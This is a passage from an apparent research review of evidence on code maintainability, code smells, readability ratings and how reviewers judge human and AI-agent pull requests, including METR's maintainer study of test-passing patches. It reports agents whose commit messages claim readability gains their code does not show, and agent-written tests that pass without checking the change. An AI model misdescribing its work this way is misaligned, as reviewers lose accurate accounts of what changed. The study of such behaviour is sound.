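Much of the apparent harm from code smells disappears once the model includes file size, because files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none. A model with file size in place of the twelve smells explained 38% of the variation in time, slightly more than the model with the smells. In the full model, no smell was significantly associated with extra time, and removing the smells did not make the model less accurate.

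Refused Bequest was significantly associated with less time (p = 0.009). This is weak evidence that the smell helps developers, because 25 of its 26 occurrences were in systems A and B, and the p-value does not account for the researchers testing twelve smells at once.

A reasonable objection to the last step is that if smells force programmers to revise a file repeatedly, the number of changes is part of the harm, and holding it constant hides that part. Sjøberg and colleagues included the number of changes as a sign of how well each programmer had done the work. But leaving it out does little to strengthen the case against smells. With only file size added to the model, Feature Envy is the one smell still significantly associated with extra time, at p = 0.04. If none of the twelve smells had any effect, there would still be a nearly even chance that at least one would reach p = 0.05.

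Timing each file separately is a more serious limitation. A method with Feature Envy may cause work in the class whose data it uses, and the plug-in would record that time under the other file. The plug-in also missed much of the work. Its times for Java files in the first round add up to about 125 hours, while Yamashita and Counsell recorded 478 hours for the same changes. Smells could have added to the time that programmers spent testing, configuring or thinking away from the editor, and this analysis would not detect it.

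These were also the first major changes to the systems, so smells had no time to accumulate. The number of smells fell by an average of 35% in D, where the programmers removed nearly all the Feature Envy, and rose by 19% in C. The low-effort changes to C made its design worse by this measure. Nobody measured a second set of changes, which might have shown whether the experts' warning about C was correct.

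*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) checked other measures at the level of whole systems. It reports that the Maintainability Index, structural measures and two smells gave conflicting results for the four systems. Only size and low cohesion were strongly associated with extra effort.

### Smells as a guide to where trouble occurs

Yamashita interviewed the six programmers every day, watched them work and recorded what got in their way. *How Good are Code Smells for Evaluating Software Maintainability?* counts a file as problematic if any programmer who worked with it had trouble with it. Violating the interface segregation principle, the SOLID rule against making classes depend on operations they don't use, stood out among the smells after the analysis allowed for file size and the amount of change. Files with this smell had 7.6 times the odds of being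 problematic, and errors and edits tended to spread from them to other files. Data Clumps, groups of values that repeatedly appear together, also count as a smell but were associated with fewer problems.

In *To what extent can maintenance problems be predicted by code smell detection?*, Yamashita and Moonen (2013) traced only roughly 30% of all recorded problems to files containing smells. The total includes problems unrelated to the source code, so no code reviewer could have foreseen all of them. Some of the severe problems arose from several smells occurring together, in one file or in files that depended on each other.

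That finding fits an experiment by Abbes and colleagues, which Sjøberg and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. In it, 24 students and professionals answered questions about open-source code. God Classes made no difference on their own, and neither did God Methods, which are overlong methods that do most of a class's work. Where both occurred, people took longer and gave fewer correct answers. An experiment with 22 students had found harm from a God Class alone, but the task was a 90-minute design exercise.

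*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a more recent review of 38 studies, found that smells in the design of classes are more consistently associated with faults than smells inside single methods. Results for directly measured maintenance effort remain inconsistent once researchers control for other factors. A reviewer who objects to a smell may therefore be right that the code is prone to faults, but has little basis for predicting how many hours of maintenance the smell will add.

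### Readability ratings and comprehension

Whole systems differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the experts' ratings. Comprehension experiments use short snippets instead, and collect both participants' opinions and their test answers.

Scalabrino and colleagues asked 46 people to understand eight code snippets each. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* describes the resulting 324 evaluations, which recorded how understandable the code seemed, how well people understood it and how long they took. The team later expanded the data to 444 evaluations by 63 developers, 50 of them students.

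In this data set, none of 121 metrics captured how well developers understood code. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the developers. According to the abstract reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability* (2021), these included metrics meant to assess readability and complexity. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better but were still far from practical use.

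The most relevant result of this experiment is that the readability metrics did not identify the code that people would understand. Researchers usually build such metrics by training a model to reproduce people's ratings of how readable snippets look. The ratings themselves might have done better than the metrics, so this is only indirect evidence against relying on ratings.

Trockman and colleagues published the reanalysis that found small correlations at the Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR 2018), under a title ending in "Combined Metrics Matter". Their result is compatible with the original one, because a metric can have a real relationship with comprehension and still be too weak for a reviewer to predict which of two functions people will understand better. With about nine evaluations per snippet, differences between participants can also hide a modest effect of the code.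 These metrics are best described as very noisy rather than systematically wrong.

In a more direct test, Börstler and Paech varied the comments in code and its use of method chains, which string several calls together on one line, as in `order.customer().address().city()`. Students rated how readable the code was, then filled in gaps in it to test their comprehension. Comments significantly affected perceived readability, but method chains did not. Neither feature significantly affected comprehension, and perceived readability was not significantly related to the test results.

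In that experiment, the students rated code as more readable when it had comments, a surface feature that did not measurably help them understand it. However, filling in gaps is a fairly shallow test, and comments may be more useful to someone who has to find the right place for a change. In Prechelt's experiments, comments that pointed out design patterns did speed up some changes. The safer conclusion is that a readability rating cannot replace a measurement of comprehension, even when the same person provides both within a few minutes.

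Developers expect comments to help, and the people Börstler and colleagues interviewed often said that documentation makes code comprehensible. The research on names reviewed in the same paper supports relying on them only up to a point. One study associated flawed names with low-quality code, so poor names give a reviewer some evidence about quality. Another found that misleading names cause more problems than meaningless ones. In the discount calculator, for example, a variable called `member_discount` that held the total of all discounts would look cleaner than one called `x` but be more likely to cause a mistake. A reviewer can spot the misleading name only by working out what the code does.

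### How a displayed score changes people's ratings

Opinions can also change when the code stays the same. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich et al., 2020) tested this with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Two randomly assigned groups had to understand the same three snippets, answer questions about them and rate how understandable they were. For each snippet, the groups saw different values that supposedly measured its comprehensibility. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people running it knew who was in which group.

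Both groups saw the same snippets. The displayed value had a large effect on their ratings but no significant effect on how long they took or how many questions they answered correctly.

Averaging ratings helps when reviewers' tastes differ, because one reviewer's generosity offsets another's harshness, but it doesn't remove this kind of error. If both reviewers have seen the same favourable score, their average will be too favourable as well. Many programming tools display quality metrics next to the code, so a reviewer's agreement with a metric is not necessarily independent evidence that the metric is right. The same problem affects research that tests a metric against people's ratings, if the raters could see the metric. Wyrich and colleagues advise researchers who collect ratings to control for such influences.

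The experiment does not show that anchored ratings lead to worse decisions, because no participant had to choose which code to merge or rewrite. Wyrich and colleagues say the practical consequences are still poorly understood.

### Does beautiful code tend to be maintainable?

The most favourable evidence for judging code by its looks comes from Maikantis, Natsiou and colleagues, in *Code Beauty is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They proposed a Code Beauty Model with fifteen measures and concluded that a programmer's first impression of code is a reasonable guide to its quality, provided the code follows basic formatting rules.

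The first part of the study measured taste. Ten software professionals ranked 20 pieces of code from most to least beautiful. One of the researchers had written all 20 to do the same job in different ways, so participants could not prefer one because it did more. Agreement was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.485 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). With ten raters, this means that the average correlation r between the rankings of any two people was

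r = (10 × 0.485 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.43

One person's sense of beauty is therefore a poor guide to another's, but group averages are much more consistent. By the usual formula for the reliability of averages, the mean ranking of ten such people should correlate at about 0.88 with that of ten others. Much of the individual disagreement is noise that averaging can remove, but averaging would not remove any preference the raters share, whether or not it relates to maintainability.

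Five of the fifteen measures helped predict the average ranking. People preferred code with more comments, fewer conditions and loops, and fewer code smells. They also tended to dislike layouts that scored as very regular, although the paper advises programmers to write regular code. The fifth measure, simplicity of layout, had a small effect. A statistical model using these five measures explained 95% of the variation in the average ranking, but with only 20 pieces of code, that figure is weak evidence of how well the model would work on new code.

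In the second part, Maikantis and colleagues measured the same five features in about 21,000 classes from eleven open-source Java projects and compared them with four metrics that other researchers have used to predict maintainability: lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, coupling and lack of cohesion. The features that people liked were generally associated with better values on all four. Simplicity of layout had an average correlation of −0.92 with lines of code and −0.75 with coupling, so classes that looked simpler tended to be shorter and less dependent on others. The share of comments also fell as classes grew longer (−0.73), though one project had a weak correlation in the opposite direction. Conditions and loops rose with cyclomatic complexity (0.83). Code smells had the weakest correlations, from 0.26 to 0.47.

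In a large sample, the features that people find beautiful correlate with the usual predictors of maintainability, mostly in the expected direction. Some of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. Cyclomatic complexity is largely a count of conditions and loops, and the simplicity score falls as a file gains blank lines, indentation levels and blocks, which longer files tend to have. All five features were also more strongly related to length than to the other three metrics. The researchers did not compare classes of equal length, a step that removed most of the apparent effect of code smells at Simula.

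In the study by Maikantis and colleagues, nobody ranked the 21,000 classes by beauty or changed them. The study therefore relates opinions about 20 pieces of code to five measures, and those measures to four metrics, but it doesn't measure the time or errors involved in changing code. Maikantis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Coleman on 53,000 lines of code, which found a link between beauty and maintainability but also used computed indexes for maintainability.

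The Simula results can partly connect developers' ratings to the effort of change. Programmers spent more time on longer files, and people tend to find the features of shorter classes more attractive. A reviewer who prefers short, simple-looking code should therefore often be right about which of two files will take less time to change.

The same preference becomes a problem when someone applies it to a whole system. Systems C and D were about the same size, at 10,440 and 11,303 lines across all languages. D had 127 files averaging 89 lines, while C had 58 averaging 180. D's files would look better one at a time, and the experts preferred its design, but D took 28 hours to change and C took 17, according to Sjøberg and colleagues' adjusted figures.

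Their statistical model suggests how this can happen. With smells and file size included, time rose in proportion to file size to the power of 0.76. Doubling the length of a file therefore multiplied the time by about 1.7, not 2. If a programmer splits a file into two equal halves and a later change requires work on both, the expected time becomes

2 × (1/2)^0.76 ≈ 1.18

times what the single file would have needed, an increase of 18%. If the change affects only one half, the expected time falls by 41%. Splitting the file saves time on average only if more than about 30% of later changes stay within one half, and a reviewer can't learn that proportion from how tidy the two new files look.

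## What reviewers notice in pull requests

Researchers can read old pull request comments to see what caught a reviewer's attention, and check the next version of the code to see whether the author acted on the comment. But the comments leave out problems the reviewer missed or decided to ignore, and they can't show whether the code became easier to change.

### Review of code written by people

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared what programmers at Microsoft wanted from review in 2012 with what they got. They surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning readability, comments, consistency and the removal of dead code. But 29% of the review comments were about code improvements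 and only 14% were about defects. Of the 78 comments about defects, most pointed out small logic errors and only six raised a high-level problem.

Some of the 17 people whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed criticized reviewers who look for easy points to raise. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. In the survey, programmers said that reviewers need to understand a change far better to find defects than to suggest improvements. Most (82%) also said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they tended to describe as deeper and less about naming or style.

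A comment about style may mean the reviewer did not understand the code well enough to say anything else. Still, the number of comments is a poor measure of attention. A reviewer can spend an hour checking the logic, find nothing wrong and leave one comment about a variable name.

In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) read 2,401 review comments from 363 open-source Java projects and judged that 1,012 (42%) asked for code that was easier to understand. They sorted a random 385 of these by the problem the reviewer raised. The most common problems were missing or poor documentation (22.3%), bad names (20.3%), complex or long-winded logic (18.2%), unnecessary code (13.2%) and formatting (10.9%). Documentation, names and formatting are surface signals, and together they make up just over half of the sample.

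Pull request authors accepted 83.9% of the 385 suggestions and later undid only two of them. The researchers see this as a sign that developers generally agree with such requests. But an author who wants a change merged also has a practical reason to accept a small request, because renaming a variable takes less time than arguing about it. Nobody tested whether the accepted edits helped anyone understand the code. In Börstler and Paech's experiment, code comments raised students' readability ratings without measurably improving their comprehension.

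Reviewers also disagree about what is readable. In one project that Oliveira and colleagues examined, a reviewer asked the author to replace an `if` statement with a one-line conditional expression, while a reviewer in another project asked for the reverse. Each request may make sense for consistency within its project, but they can't both follow from a general rule about which form is easier to understand.

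The 42% figure also depends on the researchers' interpretation. Only 50 of the 385 reviewers said they wanted clearer code. For the other comments, Oliveira and colleagues inferred the purpose from the text and the resulting edit. Their agreement before discussion was moderate (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

### Code smells that shrink by accident

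In *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019) checked how often reviewers also improve the structure of code. They compared the first and last versions of every file in 21,879 reviews from seven open-source Java projects. They looked for six code smells and measured severity as a metric divided by its permitted limit. If the limit for a class were 500 lines, for instance, a class of 600 lines would have a severity of 1.2.

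About 70% of the files had at least one code smell when the review began, and a smell became less severe in only 4% of those files. Reductions in severity were more common in reviews with more comments, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the size of the change. Judging by these figures alone, active review appears to improve design.

Pascarella and colleagues then read the discussions behind 365 of the reductions. Reviewers referred to anything resembling the smell in only 19 of them. The other 95% were side effects of requests about something else, such as fixing a defect or improving performance. For example, one file had the smell Lazy Class, which means a class so small and isolated that it may not be worth keeping. A reviewer asked for more logging in it, and the added code connected it to other classes, which reduced the smell.

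If the inspected cases are typical, reviewers deliberately reduced a smell in roughly one affected file in 500 (4% × 19/365 ≈ 0.2%). They may still care about maintainability. A reviewer sees a change to a file, and many of the smells were probably there before the change. In the Simula experiment, smells had little association with extra working time once the analysis adjusted for file size, so ignoring them may be sensible. Reviewers could also discuss design without mentioning a smell that these tools detect. The code review study does show that a better smell score after review is poor evidence that the reviewers were looking at structure.

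### Duplicate logic in agents' pull requests

Coding agents, language models that can edit files and submit changes themselves, now open many pull requests. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) examines whether agents write new code where they could have reused existing functions, and how reviewers respond. The study uses AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests.

The kind of duplication that interested them is easy to overlook. Suppose a shop's code already contains the short `discount` function from the calculator example, and an agent adds this:

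```python
def price_cut(order):
    cuts = [(order.member, 5),
            (order.coupon, 10),
            (order.quantity >= 20, 8)]
    return sum(percent for applies, percent in cuts if applies)
```

The new function is short and tidy. It returns the same result as `discount` for every order but shares almost no text with it. Tools that search for copied text would miss the duplication, and so might a reviewer who sees only the new lines. If someone later adds a student discount to one function and not the other, two parts of the shop will charge students different prices.

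To look for such cases, Huang and colleagues took a copy of the project as it stood before each pull request and extracted every function. A model then converted each function into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that code with similar behaviour should get similar lists. They did the same for the functions that the pull request added, leaving out any that a separate tool recognised as merely moved or renamed. For each new function, they found the most similar existing one, and the pull request's score was the highest of these similarities:

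score = max over new functions f [ max over existing functions g cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

Here v(f) is the embedding of function f, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With invented similarities, a pull request that adds two functions to a project with two existing ones might look like this:

| New function | Similarity to `discount` | Similarity to `print_receipt` | Highest |
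|---|---|---|---|
| `price_cut` | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| `send_reminder` | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pull request scores 0.82. The researchers chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function can cause trouble even if the rest of the change is new.

For 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the score averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The difference was statistically significant. Agents and people had similar numbers of low scores, and the gap came from scores between about 0.3 and 0.8. More familiar measures showed little difference. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines, and few changes by either group were complex.

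The agents' average of 0.2867 is a similarity score, not the share of their code that was duplicated, and there is no set value at which two functions count as doing the same job. Taking the maximum may also bias the comparison, because a pull request with more new functions has more chances of a high score. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely resembling an existing one, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of at least one close match (1 − 0.9⁵). Huang and colleagues did not adjust for the number of functions, so part of the gap could arise because agents add more of them.

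The comparison also comes from one project, which Huang and colleagues chose because it had the most pull requests in the data. They acknowledge that it may not be representative. The result is a good reason to check agents' code for duplicated logic, but it doesn't show that agents in general duplicate nearly twice as much as people do.

### What the tone of review comments can show

Huang and colleagues then measured how reviewers felt about the pull requests. They removed comments by bots and classified the rest with a model that labels English text as neutral or as one of six emotions. Neutral comments were the most common for both agents' and people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests had higher shares of neutral comments, joy and sadness, while people's had more anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

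From this they concluded that reviewers are more neutral or positive towards agents' code and miss its redundancy because it looks plausible. This summary leaves out the extra sadness. More importantly, a comment's tone doesn't show what the reviewer decided about the code. A reviewer who writes "Please delete this and call the existing function" is neutral in tone but has identified the duplication and asked the author to remove it.

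Reviewers may also sound calmer for reasons unrelated to the code. People have less cause to be angry with a program than with a colleague who keeps ignoring their advice, and the reviewer is often the person who started the agent. The emotion model was also trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may misclassify technical discussion.

The study also did not test whether the most redundant pull requests received the friendliest comments. The redundancy scores come from one project, while the emotion results are averages over many. A more direct check would be to read the reviews of highly redundant pull requests, both agent-written and human-written, and count how often a reviewer pointed out the duplication.

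Huang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the pattern. Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between answers, which could teach a model to write code that looks helpful whether or not it is well designed. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't compare models before and after such training. A simpler explanation for the redundancy is that an agent that has read only part of a project can't reuse functions it hasn't seen.

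### Commits that promise readability

Agents sometimes describe their own changes as readability improvements, and researchers can compare these descriptions with the code. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched the messages of about 1.4 million agent commits (saved sets of changes) for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found at least one in only 0.3% of them. Of these matching commits, 577 changed Python code, and the researchers could compute metrics before and after the change for 403.

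The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of these commits, but the median drop was only 0.12 points. The index also falls as code gets longer, and 71.5% of the commits added lines, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse code. For example, an agent that split a dense expression into three clear lines could lower the index while making the code easier to read.

Cyclomatic complexity gives a somewhat stronger reason for doubt. It rose in 42.7% of the commits and fell in only 9.7%. Yet simplifying logic was the most common aim among the 231 commits that Horikawa and colleagues classified, with 42.4% addressing complex, long or inadequate logic. The researchers acknowledge that a commit that mentions readability may also add a feature, which could account for the extra complexity. They also had no comparison group of human commits with similar messages, and they didn't test whether people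 understood the code better afterwards. The word "readability" in an agent's commit message is probably not a reliable sign of simpler code.

The classification also provides some evidence that agents don't mainly make cosmetic changes. Horikawa and colleagues compared their results with the review comments that Oliveira and colleagues had sorted. The percentages aren't quite comparable, because an agent's commit could have several labels while each human comment had one. If the agents' labels are scaled to add up to 100%, complex logic still accounts for about a third of them, compared with 18.2% of the problems in the human comments, and bad names account for 11%, compared with 20%. Even then, the comparison is between changes that reviewers asked for and changes that agents chose to make.

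### The theory that polish lowers a reviewer's guard

Many programmers believe that well-presented code gets an easier review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected such views in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and built a theory from them. They sampled 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit discussions from a larger collection. A language model labelled passages in these documents, and the researchers then worked out by hand how the ideas related to one another.

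In one theory, "surface plausibility" means the clean, idiomatic look of much AI-generated code. According to the theory, this look makes reviewers less suspicious and leads them to review less deeply, so they find fewer problems. Scepticism can offset this effect, because reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely and take longer. Seeing a model give different answers to the same request can make reviewers more distrustful.

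The theory predicts that if two changes contain the same fault, reviewers will spend less effort on the more polished one and miss the fault there more often, unless they are already suspicious.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they describe the theory as proposed, not validated. The documents contain arguments about review as well as accounts of it. Some promote a product, and a language model may have written others. A large number of documents shows that the idea is widespread, but people may be repeating it because it sounds plausible rather than because they have observed it.

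Another part of the theory suggests that volume, rather than polish, could explain shallow review. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and overloaded reviewers may skim all of it, whether or not it looks clean. Agents' pull requests tend to be both polished and numerous, so records of quick approvals can't show whether polish or volume is responsible.

### What reviewers report about AI-authored code

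*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Of the participants, 64.9% had less initial trust in the correctness of the AI-generated pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| What participants reported | Written by people | AI-authored |
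|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Average rank of running the code (1 = most time, 8 = least) | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Average rank of weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |

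The last two rows matter most for maintainability. Participants said that with AI-authored code they give higher priority to running it and lower priority to evaluating its design. Even if they are as suspicious as they report, they seem to respond mainly by checking that the code works. A reviewer could run `price_cut`, see correct prices and approve code that duplicates the discount rules. However, these are relative ranks, so a reviewer who spends much longer on the whole review could rank design lower and still spend more time on it than before.

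Of the 158 participants who explained why AI-written code is harder to approve, 29.1% described code that looks right but is wrong, and 27.2% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or other threats to maintainability. One wrote that duplication is hard to spot when a reviewer sees only the files that changed.

These answers are self-reported. The question about human-written code always came first, and the one about AI-authored code was on the same page, so participants may have been encouraged to report a contrast. They also weren't comparing identical code labeled as human-written or AI-authored, so their answers may reflect real differences between the pull requests they had in mind.

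*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Participants did not reject AI-authored changes outright. They were more willing to review one if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence that it worked, and had a person who would take responsibility for it. A polished description alone did not satisfy them on these points.

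### What reviewers do

GitHub records give mixed evidence on how closely people review agents' code. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 people merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. But often the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent. This happened in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers became less watchful over time, approving more and commenting less.

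Other records suggest that reviewers don't simply accept agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. It also describes a study of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, style and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as well as correctness. The extra rounds may mean closer scrutiny, but they may also mean that the code had more faults or that asking an agent for another revision takes little effort.

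An eye-tracking experiment allows a closer comparison between what reviewers say and what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not others, so only the code's supposed origin changed.

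Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On the longest passage, which had 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many participants said they had also reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the label made no difference to how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. The researchers used this distance to measure thoroughness because shorter jumps suggest closer line-by-line reading.

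Participants may have read more carefully in a way this measure misses, because someone can think harder about a line without changing how far their eyes move. Some of the extra time may also have gone on reading the label, which included the request supposedly given to the AI tool, and fourteen participants used that text in their review. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults and code smells in the files but did not assess whether participants found them. The experiment therefore supports one part of the scepticism hypothesis, that people spend longer on code they believe is AI-generated, but can't show whether they find more problems.

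The interviews suggest that people also interpret unusual structure differently depending on who they think wrote the code. One participant said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, while the same code from an AI tool would stand out as odd. If that reaction is common, reviewers give unusual structure more credit when they think a person wrote it. Another participant, a test manager, trusted the logic of AI code more than that of human code but expected AI code to have more quality problems. This participant paid little attention to the labelled code unless there was time left over.

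### Experiments that change the code itself

Khojah and colleagues changed the label on the code but not the code itself, so they did not test the effect of polish. They describe an experiment by Park and colleagues that comes closer. It tracked programmers' eyes as they read code that was either correct or incorrect and that either followed or broke a readability rule about avoiding nesting. Correctness made no difference to the total time programmers spent on the code, but their eyes rested on it for less time when it followed the rule.

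The surface-plausibility theory predicts this effect on effort, but we would also expect it if flatter code is easier to understand. Spending less time reading is a problem only if people then miss more faults.

In the second experiment, which Rahman and colleagues report in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept wrong revisions.

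That result complicates the idea that polish is dangerous. If tidying makes code simpler, for example through better names, it should help reviewers notice mistakes, even if the tidy appearance also makes them less careful. Extra layers and interfaces may also make code look more professional, but if they make it harder to check, both the added difficulty and the reduced care would lead reviewers to miss more mistakes.

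Researchers could test this directly by using Khojah and colleagues' setup, but varying the names, comments and layers instead of the label, and counting how many planted problems each participant found. For maintainability, the planted problem should be something like `price_cut`, which passes every test today and causes an error only after someone changes the discount rules.

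## Maintainers judging patches that pass the tests

A study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches (sets of edits) that had passed automated tests. That figure already allows for maintainers also rejecting some human-written code that is good enough to merge. The result suggests that tidy code does not easily win reviewers over, even when it passes its tests.

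### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The patches were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent edits a copy of the project, and automated tests check whether the edit works. METR took existing attempts by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues.

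The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted a patch or requested changes. The setup favoured the patches in some ways. The researchers deleted leftover debugging files, told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, and asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write any. But the maintainers earned an hourly fee, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they probably read more closely than an unpaid maintainer with a long queue of patches would.

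The researchers did not tell maintainers who had written each patch. Maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and suspecting that a patch came from an AI could have made them stricter. In Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, people spent longer on code they believed came from an AI tool.

### Allowing for noisy decisions

Two careful maintainers can disagree about the same patch, so some rejections reflect taste and not a defect. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they judged the average one to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. The researchers then divided every merge rate by this baseline:

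adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

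The baseline is the least reliable part of this calculation. With only 47 patches, the 68% could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A true baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The gap would disappear only if maintainers normally accepted as few as 39% of such human patches. Maintainers may also have recognised code already in their projects and approved it more readily, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide.

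The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or just that maintainer has higher standards. The researchers also tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small objections probably don't explain most of the gap.

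### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The kinds of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found fundamental faults in more of its test-passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that fell short only on code quality. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

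The rejections for faulty behaviour are the best evidence that these reviewers were not easily swayed by how a patch looked. They had been told that the patch passed its tests, but they concluded from reading it that it didn't work. Rejections for code quality are harder to interpret, because the category covers house style as well as deeper problems. A maintainer who rejects a patch over its naming may still be judging by surface signals.

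The patches also had little room for extra layers or design patterns that might impress the maintainers, since the human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The study shows that expert maintainers don't accept code just because it works, but it doesn't show whether they would recognize an elaborate design as unnecessary. METR looked for patches that passed the tests but failed review, and didn't check whether accepted patches later proved hard to change.

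The merge rates are now out of date. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch until the maintainer is satisfied. The researchers do not see the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and they expect that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. There was slight evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappeared when the researchers included only models that were the best available when they were released.

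The benchmark is also dated. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of benchmark material into training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, so the tests can hardly separate the best models any more.

### Turning maintainers' judgement into rubrics

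Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow, and the 68% baseline shows how much their decisions can vary. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a benchmark that collects maintainers' judgement in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer also wrote a rubric meant to determine whether a patch is fit to merge.

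| What the rubric covers | How a patch is checked |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | A program runs the maintainer's tests on it |
| Does the project still build and follow its style rules? | A program runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | The same tests must fail on the old code |
| Does the patch stay within its task? | Limits apply to the files, the number of lines and the place of the edits |
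| Is the code idiomatic and readable? | A model judge reads the patch against written instructions |

Some criteria are blockers, faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge. They include correctness but can also include performance or scope. Non-blockers, such as style and readability, affect the score without deciding whether the patch passes:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of criteria that it meets

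Under this rule, a patch that fails a single blocker scores zero, even if it meets every readability criterion. A patch that passes every blocker and misses only readability criteria worth a fifth of the total weight would score 80%.

Running the agent's tests on the old code can catch tests that don't check the agent's change. Suppose an agent adds a student discount to the calculator and writes a test that checks the 5% discount for members. The test passes, but it would have passed before the change too. A useful test for student discounts has to fail on the old code. This is only a minimum requirement. A test that calls a new function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks the price.

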